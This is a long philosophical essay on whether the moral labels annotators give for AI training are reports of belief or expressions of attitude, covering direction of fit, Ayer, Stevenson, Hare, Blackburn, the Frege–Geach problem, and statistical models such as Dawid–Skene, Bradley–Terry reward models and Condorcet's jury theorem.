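# Expressivism, quasi-realism and whether moral labels are preference data or belief reports

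## What a moral label is and two ways to model it

A moral label is a person's recorded verdict on the moral quality of an act, a statement or a piece of text that an AI system has produced. It may be a category such as "wrong" or "harmful", a rating on a scale, or a choice of the better of two items. Developers recruit or pay annotators to supply these labels in bulk, then use them to train classifiers that flag harmful text and scoring systems that steer chatbots towards some answers and away from others. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1920s over what a moral judgment is. Some think it is a belief, true or false like any other, while expressivists think it expresses an attitude such as disapproval. The dispute matters in practice because anyone who fits a statistical model to moral labels has to decide what the labels are data about.

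Suppose ten annotators must each tick "wrong" or "not wrong" for "reading a partner's messages without asking", and six tick "wrong" while four tick "not wrong". We can read the marks as answers to a question with a right answer, in which case either four or six people got it wrong. We can also read them as showing that six people disapprove of the practice and four do not, in which case nobody need have made a mistake. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on the training method that uses human comparisons to shape chatbot behaviour, argues that answers to annotation tasks often represent no genuine preference. Some of the ten may have had no view about partners' messages until they saw the form. A six-to-four split among such people is not a division of opinion, and no method of combining their marks will make it one.

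### Belief, attitude and direction of fit

Philosophers usually separate beliefs from desires and similar attitudes by *direction of fit*. The standard illustration is Elizabeth Anscombe's, and *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) quotes it at the start of its critique. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list doesn't match his basket, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective's record doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in the record. A belief is like the record because it needs correcting when it doesn't match the world. A desire is like the shopping list because a mismatch gives the person who has the desire a reason to change the world.

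This applies to an annotator who ticks "wrong" for reading a partner's messages. If the tick records a belief, and the act is in fact harmless and permissible, the tick is an error and somebody should correct it. If it records disapproval, the fact that many people read their partners' messages does not discredit it, and the annotator would like people's behaviour to change.

The metaphor of direction of fit is easier to use than to define. Michael Smith tried to make it precise by comparing how beliefs and desires respond to contrary perceptions. A belief that it is raining tends to disappear when a person perceives dry weather, whereas a desire for rain tends to last. Sobel and Copp offer counterexamples for both belief and desire. A driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road still believes that the road is dry, and a fair-weather fan stops wanting her team to win once it starts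 losing. Requiring that the person accept what the perception shows would make the definition circular, because accepting it is already believing it. Sobel and Copp object to direction of fit as an analysis of what belief and desire are, but they do not doubt that the two are subject to different standards, and the contrast between two kinds of label needs only that difference.

We shouldn't expect a quick test on the annotators to show whether their labels report beliefs or express attitudes. If the six were told that the couple had agreed to share their phones, several would probably switch to "not wrong". They could be correcting a false belief about the act's wrongness. But attitudes also respond to facts, so they could instead have disapproved of snooping and now see that none took place.

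*Cognitivism* is the view that moral judgments are beliefs and can be true or false. It does not require that any of them be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* points out that an error theorist, who thinks all moral statements are false, is also a cognitivist. *Expressivism* is the view that moral sentences get their meaning from the non-descriptive attitudes they express. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* divides it into a psychological claim, that moral sentences express states unlike beliefs, and a claim about meaning, that those states give the sentences their content. Both claims matter, because a cognitivist can accept that people who call something wrong usually disapprove of it.

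Readers most often confuse expressivism with *subjectivism*, which holds that a moral sentence reports the speaker's own attitude and is true if the speaker has it. Subjectivism is therefore a form of cognitivism, because it treats a moral sentence as stating a belief about the speaker's attitude. Someone who replies "No, you don't" contradicts "I disapprove of stealing", which reports an attitude, but does not contradict "Stealing is wrong", which expressivists say expresses one.

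A. J. Ayer (1936), in *Language, Truth and Logic*, used almost the same test. If I call tolerance a virtue and you answer that I don't approve of it, you contradict me according to subjectivism but not according to Ayer, who held that I expressed my feelings without making a statement about them, just as people can show boredom by yawning without saying that they are bored. He also argued against subjectivism that a man who admits he sometimes approves of what is wrong does not contradict himself, but he would if "wrong" meant "what I disapprove of".

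Charles Stevenson, another early defender of the attitude view, also raised two objections to subjectivism, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. First, people who merely report their own attitudes to torture do not disagree about torture. Second, if wrongness depended on what attitudes people have, introspection or a popular vote could settle moral questions. Both objections apply to the ten annotators. For a subjectivist, all ten marks can be true at once, with six accurately reporting disapproval and four accurately reporting its absence, so the split contains no conflict. An expressivist who follows Stevenson can say that the two groups do conflict, because one opposes what the other would allow. Ayer went further and concluded that it makes no sense to ask which side is right. Later expressivists, especially the quasi-realists, have tried to show that an attitude can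 be mistaken even though it doesn't describe a fact.

### A model with a hidden correct label

Statisticians faced the problem of conflicting labels in medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating how often the people who compile patient records make mistakes when the true answer is unknown. The method is the standard example of a *belief-report model*, which treats each label as noisy evidence about a correct answer.

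Suppose each item has one correct label, which nobody observes. Call it z. Let p_k be the prevalence of category k, meaning the share of all items whose correct label is k. Each annotator j has a table of response probabilities, where θ_j(k, l) is the probability that j gives the label l to an item whose correct label is k. An annotator's accuracy is the part of the table where l equals k. Write y_j for the label that annotator j actually gave to the item, and J for the number of annotators. Then, if the annotators' errors are independent, Bayes's rule gives

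P(z = k, given the labels) ∝ p_k × θ_1(k, y_1) × θ_2(k, y_2) × … × θ_J(k, y_J)

where ∝ means "is proportional to": one works out the right-hand side for every category and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives a small example with three annotators, and its two categories can just as well be "wrong" and "not wrong". Suppose 20 per cent of items are wrong. The first annotator ticks "wrong" for 75 per cent of the items that are wrong and 40 per cent of those that are not. The second does so for 65 and 30 per cent, and the third for 90 and 20 per cent. On one item, the first two tick "wrong" and the third ticks "not wrong". Multiplying the share of items in each category by the probabilities of these three responses gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for "wrong" and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768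 for "not wrong". After rescaling, the probability that the item is wrong is 0.11. It is low despite the two "wrong" votes because those two annotators tick "wrong" too freely and most items are not wrong.

The response tables are estimated from the labels themselves. Dawid and Skene's procedure starts from a provisional guess at the correct labels, estimates each annotator's table from that guess, uses the tables to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. An annotator who ticks "wrong" nine times in ten whatever the item has no effect on the inferred labels, because their tick is equally likely under either answer. An annotator who is reliably contrary is as informative as one who is reliably right. But Passonneau and Carpenter add that with too many contrary annotators the procedure cannot distinguish true answers from false ones, and this limit applies directly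 to moral labels. In practice, "accuracy" here means fitting the pattern that best explains everyone's answers, on the assumption that most people do better than chance. The calculation would be the same if z stood for "wrong by the local custom" or "wrong according to the instruction sheet", so it takes a further argument to show that z is the moral truth.

A subjectivist can't use the model in this form. If each tick is a report of the annotator's own feelings, the item has ten correct answers, one per annotator, and there is no shared z for them to be right or wrong about.

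### A model with strengths of preference

The other model grew up around taste tests and chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, although, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, recount, Ernst Zermelo had already worked it out for chess players in the 1920s. In a *preference model* each label is a choice, and how strongly the chooser favours each option governs the choice. Give option A a strength u_A and option B a strength u_B. The probability that the chooser picks A is

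P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. With equal strengths the probability is one half. A lead of 1 gives A a probability of 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Only the difference counts: add 100 to both strengths and every prediction stays the same, so the zero point of the scale has no meaning. A set of comparisons can place one act above another, but it cannot by itself locate the line between wrong and permissible.

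The formula is also restrictive. If people choose A over B by odds of three to one, and B over C by two to one, it implies that they choose A over C by six to one. This claim can be tested, and real choices may not fit it. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, reports that the model usually fitted his data from food technology and consumer research. When it failed, one of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked and that influenced comparisons involving that product. Whether the model fits moral comparisons equally well is an empirical question.

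Reward models use this second formula. A reward model is a network that takes a piece of text and returns a score, and the scores serve as u_A and u_B. Annotators see two chatbot answers and choose one. Training then adjusts the network's scores so that the formula gives the annotators' choices the highest possible probability. Developers then train the chatbot with these scores as rewards, which makes it more likely to produce high-scoring answers. People who use the mathematics also tend to adopt the vocabulary of preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which criticises this habit, finds that an approach based on preferences dominates both theory and practice in the field, whether openly or under names like "reward" and "utility".

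### Format is one choice, interpretation another

The format of a question and the interpretation of its answer are separate decisions. A question can ask for a verdict on one item or a comparison of two, and in either case the answer can be interpreted as the report of a belief or the expression of an attitude. Treating all single-item verdicts as belief data and all choices between two items as preference data confuses these decisions.

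Bradley's model uses the same formula for preferences and for judgments of fact. The responses in a tasting experiment, he writes, may be preferences, or they may be judgments of which sample is sweeter, smoother or whiter, and he proposes to speak "loosely" of preference judgments in all these cases. Which of two drinks has more sugar is a question with an answer that a laboratory could supply, unlike the question of which one a taster likes better. Hamilton and colleagues also list uses in journal citations, educational assessment and chess. In chess, u is a player's strength, and nobody's preference is involved.

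One derivation of the Bradley–Terry formula shows why it is compatible with both cognitivism and expressivism. Suppose that each item produces an impression of a certain size, that the size varies randomly from one occasion to the next, and that the person picks whichever item made the bigger impression. If the variation has a suitable distribution, the formula follows. A cognitivist can interpret the variation as error in perceiving how wrong something is, while an expressivist can interpret it as ordinary variation in feeling. Both interpretations predict the same choice frequencies, so no set of choices can distinguish between them.

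Researchers can ask the ten annotators whether reading a partner's messages or reading a partner's diary is worse, and treat the answers as evidence about a correct ranking that some people discern better than others. They can also keep the original form with its two boxes and treat each tick as a choice between condemning and letting pass, with u_A − u_B as the strength of the pull towards condemning. This turns a verdict on a single item into preference data.

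The wording of an instruction sometimes favours one interpretation. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, examines typical instructions and finds that a bare request to evaluate whether an output is offensive is compatible with quite different ideas of the annotator's job. "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" is much more definite. It asks for a belief about other people's reactions, which an annotator could report correctly while finding nothing offensive in the text. A question about which output the annotator prefers need not be a request for evidence about anything. Most moral labelling seems closer to the bare request, which leaves whoever uses the data to decide how to interpret the labels.

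Three questions depend on that interpretation. One is what state of mind a moral label expresses. Cognitivists and expressivists have long disputed this question, but about imaginary speakers rather than annotators.

Another is what to do when labels conflict. In an example from Bradley, two judges compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets. The first judge chose the meat from one of the diets in only one of its ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven of ten. When the results are pooled, that diet has eight wins out of twenty, a middling score that describes neither judge. If the judges were estimating something like fat content, pooling may be a sensible way to average out their errors. If they were saying what they liked, the pooled score omits the main finding, that they like different things.

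The two readings differ on what a value model, meaning any trained system that scores things as better or worse, can be wrong about. Suppose all ten annotators had ticked "not wrong", and the system trained on their labels agreed. On the belief reading, the annotators and the system might all be mistaken. On the simplest attitude reading, there is nothing more for the system to get wrong once it predicts all ten ticks correctly.

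## The case for treating moral labels as reports of belief

An annotator who labels reading a partner's messages "wrong" can also say that it is true that the practice is wrong, that she used to doubt it, and that a friend persuaded her. People say the same kinds of things about the boiling point of water or the date of a battle. Cognitivists think the simplest explanation is that moral judgments are beliefs too.

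Grammar gives cognitivists some support. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism*, "Sam is good" has the same structure as "Sam is four-legged", and the same logic governs both, so one act cannot be good and bad at once. Moral sentences also serve as premises. Someone can argue that if reading a partner's messages is wrong, then so is asking a friend to read them, that reading them is wrong, and that asking the friend is therefore wrong. This inference is easy to explain if moral sentences state things a person can believe. It is much harder for expressivists to explain, a difficulty known as the Frege–Geach problem. But grammar can mislead. According to the same entry, "nothing" can be the subject of a sentence without naming anything. Cognitivists therefore also appeal to how people reach moral views and give them up.

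Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, considers someone deciding how much to give to charity. She gathers facts, thinks about similar cases, asks herself whether self-interest is swaying her and talks to people whose judgment she respects. Lohmar argues that all this would be pointless unless she expected it to lead to a more accurate answer. Afterwards she often sees that her first reaction rested on too little information or missed something important. By contrast, people who stop liking sweet wine do not usually conclude that they were mistaken to like it. Lohmar's example is good evidence of how people regard their moral judgments but weaker evidence of what those judgments are, since someone who only wanted her disapproval to be well informed would prepare in much the same way.

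Cognitivists also need an account of moral knowledge. *Epistemology Moral* (2014) describes a model based on perception, in which conscience lets us distinguish virtue from vice much as eyesight lets us distinguish blue from red. Learning about morality from other people is harder to explain, because we readily defer to experts on most subjects, but deferring to someone else about right and wrong seems suspicious. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* attributes this suspicion to our ordinary suspicion of deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to judge than we are. On this explanation, moral judgments can still be beliefs. It also fits the belief-report model fairly well, because a peer's opinion can still be evidence, and the opinions of many peers can be more evidence than one.

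### What would make a label correct

None of this requires *moral realism*, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. The mathematics of pooling votes requires only that some correct answer be fixed independently of the voting, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* allows that a norm a society has already constructed could supply one. But cognitivism is not enough by itself, because if the error theorists are right, every label of "wrong" is false and there is no point in weighing the labels against each other.

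A developer who uses the belief-report model can choose among three targets. The first is a mind-independent moral fact, for which the labels are evidence. The question of whether it is wrong to read a partner's messages then has the same correct answer for every annotator in every country, and all ten annotators could get it wrong.

If the labels are evidence about a community's standard, an answer is correct when it matches that community's norms on the practice. An annotator could answer correctly while privately thinking the norms absurd. The developer has to specify the community and must not define its standard as whatever these ten annotators choose, because the majority would then be right by definition and there would be nothing to estimate. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, built a model for estimating this kind of standard when an anthropologist knows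 neither the right answers to questions about a culture nor which informants know them. Their model applies only if one answer key holds for all the informants. They conclude that the informants may not share a standard if some informants' answers correlate negatively with others'.

The remaining target is what the annotator's own standard implies. *Moral Disagreement* (Tersman 2021) describes relativists who think that a speaker who calls an act right is claiming, roughly, that her own moral standards permit it. This is close to subjectivism, but it leaves more room for error. Suppose an annotator holds that nobody may go through another adult's private correspondence, but labels reading another adult's text messages "not wrong" because it has not occurred to her that they are correspondence. She has reported her feelings accurately but is mistaken about what her standard implies. On this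 target, annotators with the same standards can contradict each other, but those with different standards need separate answer keys. Pooling labels therefore makes sense only among people who share a standard, or across repeated answers from one person.

### A hundred and one annotators

The best-known argument for trusting a pooled verdict comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose an item has two possible labels, one of them correct. Each of n annotators, where n is odd, has the same probability p of giving the correct one, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

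P(majority right) = Σ C(n, m) × p^m × (1 − p)^(n − m), summed over every m greater than n/2

where m is the number of annotators who are right and C(n, m) is the number of ways of choosing m people from n. If p is above one half, this probability rises as n grows and approaches 1.

If each annotator is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority of three annotators is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65 per cent. With eleven annotators the majority is right 75 per cent of the time, and with 101 about 98 per cent. This is because 101 such annotators give 60.6 correct labels on average, with a standard deviation of about 5, and the majority is wrong only when 50 or fewer labels are correct. If each annotator is right only 40 per cent of the time, the effect reverses, and the majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

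The same assumptions give an answer for the ten annotators who split six to four. If "wrong" and "not wrong" were equally likely beforehand, each tick of "wrong" multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tick of "not wrong" divides them by 1.5. The two extra ticks of "wrong" leave odds of 2.25 to one, a probability of 69 per cent. If a hundred annotators split sixty to forty, the proportions are the same, but the twenty extra ticks raise the odds to more than 3,000 to one. Hardly anyone would be that confident about a contested moral question on the basis of a sixty-to-forty split.

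The problem is the assumption that annotators' votes are independent. Annotators who never see each other's answers can still make the same mistakes because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, shared evidence, language and concepts push many people's votes the same way. Annotators from one culture have usually learned what privacy and loyalty are from similar families, schools and television. They also read the same instructions. In the study *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), three people from a pool of five labelled each item, with instructions to take the scenario as stated, assume ordinary circumstances and set aside law and etiquette unless directly relevant. These rules remove some irrelevant differences between annotators, but they also give everyone the same framing.

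Suppose, for example, that a culture prepares its members well for three-quarters of the items and misleads them on the rest. Each annotator is right 70 per cent of the time on the easier items and 30 per cent of the time on the misleading ones, so average accuracy is still 60 per cent. A majority of 101 annotators is then almost always right on the easier items and almost never right on the misleading ones. Its overall accuracy is 75 per cent, whereas Condorcet's formula predicts 98. A million annotators from the same culture would do no better. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), who describe the independence of voters as "notoriously violated", replace Condorcet's theorem with a more modest one, in which large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. A developer therefore still has reason to hire more annotators, up to a point. In the example, eleven annotators already reach 71 per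 cent, and after that the money would be better spent on people with a different upbringing.

Comparing countries can test independence and competence together. Suppose two pools of 101 people in different countries each met Condorcet's conditions, with each person 60 per cent accurate, and both pools were tracking the same moral facts. Their majorities would disagree on only about 4 per cent of items. If they disagreed much more often about the same acts in the same circumstances, at least one pool must be less accurate than that or have correlated errors. If the labels instead track each community's own standards, frequent disagreement would not show this, because both majorities may be correct about their own communities.

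### Choosing and weighting annotators

If a label is evidence about a correct answer, a developer should look for people who are good at finding that answer. Lohmar argues that moral philosophers are more reliable than the average person because they have more time for moral questions, know the arguments and have colleagues who criticise their conclusions. A cheaper option is to give ordinary annotators more time and let them discuss the hard items. Discussion may improve each person's judgment, but it also makes their errors more alike. Lohmar acknowledges that in a badly biased population, someone could be far more reliable than average and still do worse than chance. Competence also depends on what the label is meant to track, and a hairdresser may be a much better guide than a philosopher to what the neighbours think.

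The developer should then measure how far annotators agree, pool their labels and give less weight to unreliable annotators. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, did this with more than 250,000 labels from nearly 700 annotators. The labels recorded which moral values a text expresses, such as care or loyalty, rather than whether an act is wrong. Skorski and Landowska used a version of Dawid and Skene's model to estimate the correct labels, then ranked three language models against the human annotators. The language models typically came in the top quarter. Of the texts estimated to express a given value, the humans missed 52.7 per cent on average and the language models missed 19.4 per cent. If the humans' misses were independent at that rate, adding annotators would make a simple majority vote more likely to miss such a text. A model that estimates each annotator's errors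 can correct for this tendency to under-label.

Discounting annotators also carries risks. The cultural consensus model of Romney and colleagues can estimate substantial differences in competence among people who are equally competent, and *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013) offers a statistical test for ruling this out. Dissent may also be systematic. In *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), a text classifier predicted individual moral labels better once it had a component for each annotator's perspective. The paper concludes that disagreement is a learnable feature rather than noise, and urges researchers to stop training universal classifiers to predict a single "ground truth". A cognitivist need not go that far, because systematic errors are predictable too, like those of a thermometer that always reads two degrees high. But the result is evidence against assuming that an annotator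 who is often in the minority has been careless.

### Accuracy or conformity

Critics object that a moral annotator's "accuracy" may measure only conformity to the majority. A weather forecaster's predictions can be checked against the weather, but nobody has a record of which acts were really wrong to check moral labels against.

The problem can be seen in Romney and colleagues' model, in which informant i knows the answer to a question with probability D_i and otherwise guesses. With two possible answers, informants i and j give the same answer with probability (1 + D_i × D_j)/2. Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 78 per cent of items, Ann and Cal on 70 per cent, and Ben and Cal on 67.5 per cent. The products of their competences must then be 0.56, 0.40 and 0.35, and the only values that fit are 0.8 for Ann, 0.7 for Ben and 0.5 for Cal. This calculation ranks the three by knowledge without an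 answer key. But Cal would get the same score if he differed from the others because he alone had noticed that a common practice was wrong. An abolitionist labelling items about slavery in a slaveholding society would have received a very low score.

More data of the same kind would not help. Dawid and Skene's model fits the same annotations equally well if "wrong" and "not wrong" are swapped throughout its hidden labels, so it has to assume that most annotators do better than chance. Skorski and Landowska make a weak version of that assumption, which is reasonable for their task because someone can reread the text. They had an independent expert review posts in which the language models had found much more moral content than the annotators, and the expert agreed with the models in most cases. But a second opinion on whether an act is wrong would only add another label of the same kind.

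Agreement can also rise for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Spizzirri (2026) points out in *The Specification Trap* that the same recorded choice may come from a deep commitment, a whim, a misunderstanding or a wish to conform. Annotators who try to guess what the others will tick will look more competent. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) openly accept this limitation in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, saying that they put "coherence over correctness". They pooled several language models' judgments of about 42,500 everyday dilemmas, weighted each model by its estimated reliability, and adjusted models that were far from the consensus.

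How much the objection matters depends on what the labels are meant to measure. It matters little for measuring a community's standard, provided the annotators represent the community, because accuracy there is close to agreement with its members. Agreement with other people is the wrong test of whether a label reflects an annotator's own standard. The objection is most serious for anyone who hopes to discover mind-independent moral facts, and cognitivists with that hope have three main replies.

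Checking moral labels for coherence can expose errors without a vote. In reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as the dominant method in moral philosophy, people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two agree. An annotator has made a mistake if she thinks she may read her partner's messages but condemns him for reading hers, while seeing no relevant difference between the two cases. But coherence doesn't show which of the two judgments she should drop, and a set of prejudices can also be coherent.

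Another reply appeals to clear cases. The blog post *moral lottery* (2011) suggests that if we met an alien species, we would judge its moral reliability by its judgments and practices, and would be reassured to find it generally sympathetic and altruistic. A developer can similarly plant items such as torture for amusement among the rest and discount anyone who ticks "not wrong". The developer's own moral beliefs determine the correct answers to those items, but this is less damaging than it sounds, since every eye test also relies on somebody's eyesight. A bigger problem is that judging the clear cases correctly may be little evidence of reliability on the others. In the example of the culture that misleads its members on a quarter of the items, some of those items could be ones that everyone there finds clear. If the developer belongs to the same culture, the planted answers will repeat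 its mistakes.

The third reply is that correct answers should stay stable as people learn more. Asking the same question again is a poor test of this. In *MM-SCALE* (2026), annotators rated how morally acceptable actions were in the setting shown in an image. When asked to reconfirm 5,284 of their ratings, they changed 366, or 6.9 per cent. So the ratings were not random, but preferences, such as people's favourite foods, are fairly stable too. A better test would give annotators the relevant facts and the strongest opposing arguments, then see whether their answers converged. Cognitivists have some reason to expect convergence because, as Tersman recounts, they trace much moral disagreement to ignorance of non-moral facts, self-interest, prejudice and lack of reflection. The evidence is mixed. Psychologists have found that white Americans in the South are more accepting of violence in response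 to insults than those in the North, and some philosophers argue, tentatively, that this difference would survive full information. If it did, both sides' answers would be stable, so stability could not show which was correct.

Information is still the most useful of the three tests because it can reveal a mistake that the majority shares. For example, all ten annotators might have ticked "wrong" without knowing that the couple had agreed to share their phones.

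## The case for treating moral labels as expressions of attitude

Expressivists can agree that annotators think about their labels, gather facts and change their minds. But they think an annotator who ticks "wrong" is expressing opposition to the act, not describing it as having a property called wrongness. They have offered several accounts of the state of mind this involves.

### From emotions to plans

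Ayer held that moral judgments express emotions. He argued that "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that the person stole the money, and that the other words express disapproval, as a horrified tone of voice would. He thought "Stealing money is wrong" states nothing, and compared it to writing "Stealing money!!" with exclamation marks that conventionally show disapproval. He thought that moral words also arouse feeling and prompt action, some more forcefully than others. In his view, "It is your duty to tell the truth" is close to a command, while "It is good to tell the truth" is little more than a suggestion.

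Stevenson put more weight on influence. His *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937) offered "I do like this; do so as well" as a rough translation of "This is good", and compared the difference between older theories and his own to that between describing a desert and irrigating it. Words can influence people because they have *emotive meaning*, a tendency acquired through long use to express and arouse feelings. "Old maid" and "elderly spinster" describe the same woman, but the first is more likely to offend her. Stevenson's *Ethics and Language* (1944) gave description a larger place. In the revised wording given in Allan's *A Defence of Emotivism*, "This is good" attributes certain qualities to a thing, while the word "good" also expresses the speaker's approval and invites the hearer's. An annotator filling in a form alone has no hearer to influence, so her label fits the part of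 Stevenson's account about expression better than the part about influence.

R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, thought the emotivists had confused what people do in making a moral judgment with the effects of making it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he took a moral judgment to be a prescription. On this view, anyone who sincerely accepts that Ann ought to keep her promise must also accept the imperative "Let Ann keep her promise". Hare thought prescriptions come from principles. In his example from *The Language of Morals* (1952), someone who decides not to say something because it is false is applying a principle against saying what is false.

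In *Spreading the Word* (1984), Simon Blackburn imagines a language that replaces moral predicates with "Boo!" and "Hooray!", attached to descriptions of acts. These words express an attitude, which he describes in *Ruling Passions* (1998) as a practical stance that a person tends to hold on to and act from. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard argues that moral judgments express acceptance of norms. For moral wrongness, these norms concern when guilt and resentment make sense. He replaced norms with plans in *Thinking How to Live* (2003), where to think leaving is the thing to do is to plan to leave. People can also make such plans for situations they will never face.

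These differences matter when modelling labels. An annotator's anger may pass before the next item, but a norm she accepts should lead her to give an item the same label next week, and it also applies to cases she has not yet seen.

### Why think it is an attitude

Moral judgments seem to motivate people. *Motivational internalism* is the view that nobody sincerely judges an act wrong without being at least somewhat motivated to act accordingly, such as by avoiding it or condemning those who do it. Stevenson spoke of the "magnetism" of goodness, meaning that someone who recognises a thing as good must thereby become more inclined to act in its favour. We should expect this if moral judgments are attitudes, whereas many philosophers in the tradition of David Hume think a belief can motivate someone only in combination with a desire.

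The obvious objection is that people often fail to do what they think they ought to do. This is an acute problem for Hare, because on his view someone who thinks "I ought to stop" has told herself to stop. He first replied that such people either are psychologically unable to act or are using "ought" in a weakened sense. He later accepted that the failure has different explanations in different cases. A more modest internalist could say only that moral judgments usually come with motivation, but cognitivists can explain that too, since most people want to avoid doing wrong.

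Even the strict version of internalism would not establish expressivism. Mark Schroeder remarks in *Expression for Expressivists* that the argument from internalism, unless something is added to it, seems to support at best an "adulterated" expressivism. *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism* makes the similar point that a judgment could both endorse an act and ascribe a property to it. So the link with motivation is a reason to think that a moral label carries an attitude, but not that it carries nothing else. Annotation is also a poor place to look for the link, because people judging the conduct of strangers rarely have a chance to act on their judgments.

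Stevenson also drew on G. E. Moore's *open question argument*, which holds that however many scientifically knowable facts we have about a thing, we can still sensibly ask whether it is good. Moore concluded that goodness is a property science cannot reach, while Stevenson concluded that someone who asks whether a thing is good is asking for influence, a request that no list of facts could make pointless. The argument also applies to labels, since someone who knows that 94 per cent of annotators ticked "wrong" can still ask whether the act is wrong. Stevenson considered defining the good as whatever most people would approve of if they knew its nature and consequences, and he dismissed this as "democratic propaganda in the guise of a definition". A developer who defines moral correctness as the majority label is open to the same objection.

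The open question argument is less effective against a cognitivist who doesn't offer a definition of "wrong". People could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O before they discovered that it was. If wrongness is a natural property that takes work to identify, the question of whether an act with that property is wrong would also seem open.

Finally, expressivism assumes less than some forms of realism. It needs only people and their attitudes, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whereas some realists need properties that somehow motivate whoever notices them, which J. L. Mackie found hard to believe in. Expressivism can also explain why two acts cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. Hare argues that people must be consistent in what they commend and condemn. An annotator who condemns one of two acts but not the other, when the acts are identical in every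 non-moral respect, is being inconsistent. We can say this without a law connecting moral properties to natural ones.

How much expressivism gains by doing without moral facts depends on the alternatives. Ayer argued from the principle that a meaningful statement must be either true by definition or open to empirical test, but few philosophers now accept it. Error theory also does without moral facts, but it treats every label of "wrong" as false. Expressivists need not accept that conclusion, and quasi-realists also hope to keep talk of moral truth.

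### Lying and the little brother

Peter Geach, building on a point of Gottlob Frege's, raised the best-known objection to this family of views. The usual example is an argument of three lines:

1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

The conclusion clearly follows. Ayer's account works for the first line, which becomes something like "Lying!!" But someone who has not made up her mind about lying can accept the second line, so the words "lying is wrong" cannot be expressing her disapproval there. If the words change meaning between the two lines, the argument fails in the same way as this one about a riverbank: "This is a bank. If this is a bank, it lends money. So it lends money." This is the *Frege–Geach problem*. It arises for "and", "or" and "not" as well as "if", and wherever else a moral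 sentence appears without the speaker asserting it.

Hare replied that a whole sentence need not express what its parts express on their own. "Grass is not green" is true in different circumstances from "Grass is green", but "green" means the same thing in both. Expressivists need a rule for working out the state of mind a complex sentence expresses from the states its parts express. The rule also has to show why it is inconsistent to accept the premises of a valid moral argument and reject its conclusion.

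Blackburn proposed such a rule in 1984, treating a conditional as expressing an attitude towards a combination of attitudes. Schroeder (2011), in *Higher-Order Attitudes, Frege's Abyss, and the Truth in Propositions*, finds the idea clearest in negative form. On this version, to accept line 2 is to disapprove of condemning lying without also condemning getting your brother to lie. A person who accepts lines 1 and 2 but not line 3 therefore disapproves of her own state of mind. Blackburn said she has a "fractured sensibility".

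This does explain what is wrong with her, but Mark van Roojen pointed out that it also counts invalid arguments as valid. On Blackburn's account, line 2 expresses the same attitude as "It is wrong to condemn lying without condemning getting your brother to lie", so the argument should remain valid if we swap one sentence for the other, but it doesn't. Perhaps it is wrong to hold that pair of views because doing so sets a bad example to children, but that wouldn't tell us whether it is wrong to get your brother to lie. Blackburn could reply that "if" expresses some special attitude that "wrong" does not. The problem would then return for any predicate that expressed the special attitude, and it is hard to see why there couldn't be one. Schroeder long thought this objection fatal, but by 2011 he was less sure.

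### Too few places for "not"

Expressivists have as much trouble explaining "not" as they do explaining "if". Nicholas Unwin showed this around 2000, and Schroeder (2008) developed the point in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*. "Not" can go in three places in "Jon thinks that lying is wrong", each giving a different meaning, but it can go in only two places in "Jon disapproves of lying".

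| What Jon thinks | In terms of disapproval |
|---|---|
| Jon thinks that lying is wrong | Jon disapproves of lying |
| Jon does not think that lying is wrong | Jon does not disapprove of lying |
| Jon thinks that lying is not wrong | ? |
| Jon thinks that not lying is wrong | Jon disapproves of not lying |

In the second row, Jon may have no view. In the third, he thinks lying is permissible, and in the last, he thinks it is obligatory. The third row has no translation because "disapproves" replaces both "thinks" and "wrong", so a "not" can't go between them.

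Schroeder shows that the missing state cannot be disapproval of something else. Suppose "Working on Sundays is not wrong" expressed disapproval of some act x. Its conflict with "Working on Sundays is wrong" could then be explained only if x were incompatible with working on Sundays. By the same reasoning, "Not working on Sundays is not wrong" would express disapproval of some y that is incompatible with not working on Sundays. Then x requires not working and y requires working, so x and y are incompatible, and disapproving of both should be inconsistent. But someone can consistently think that people may work on Sundays or not, as they please.

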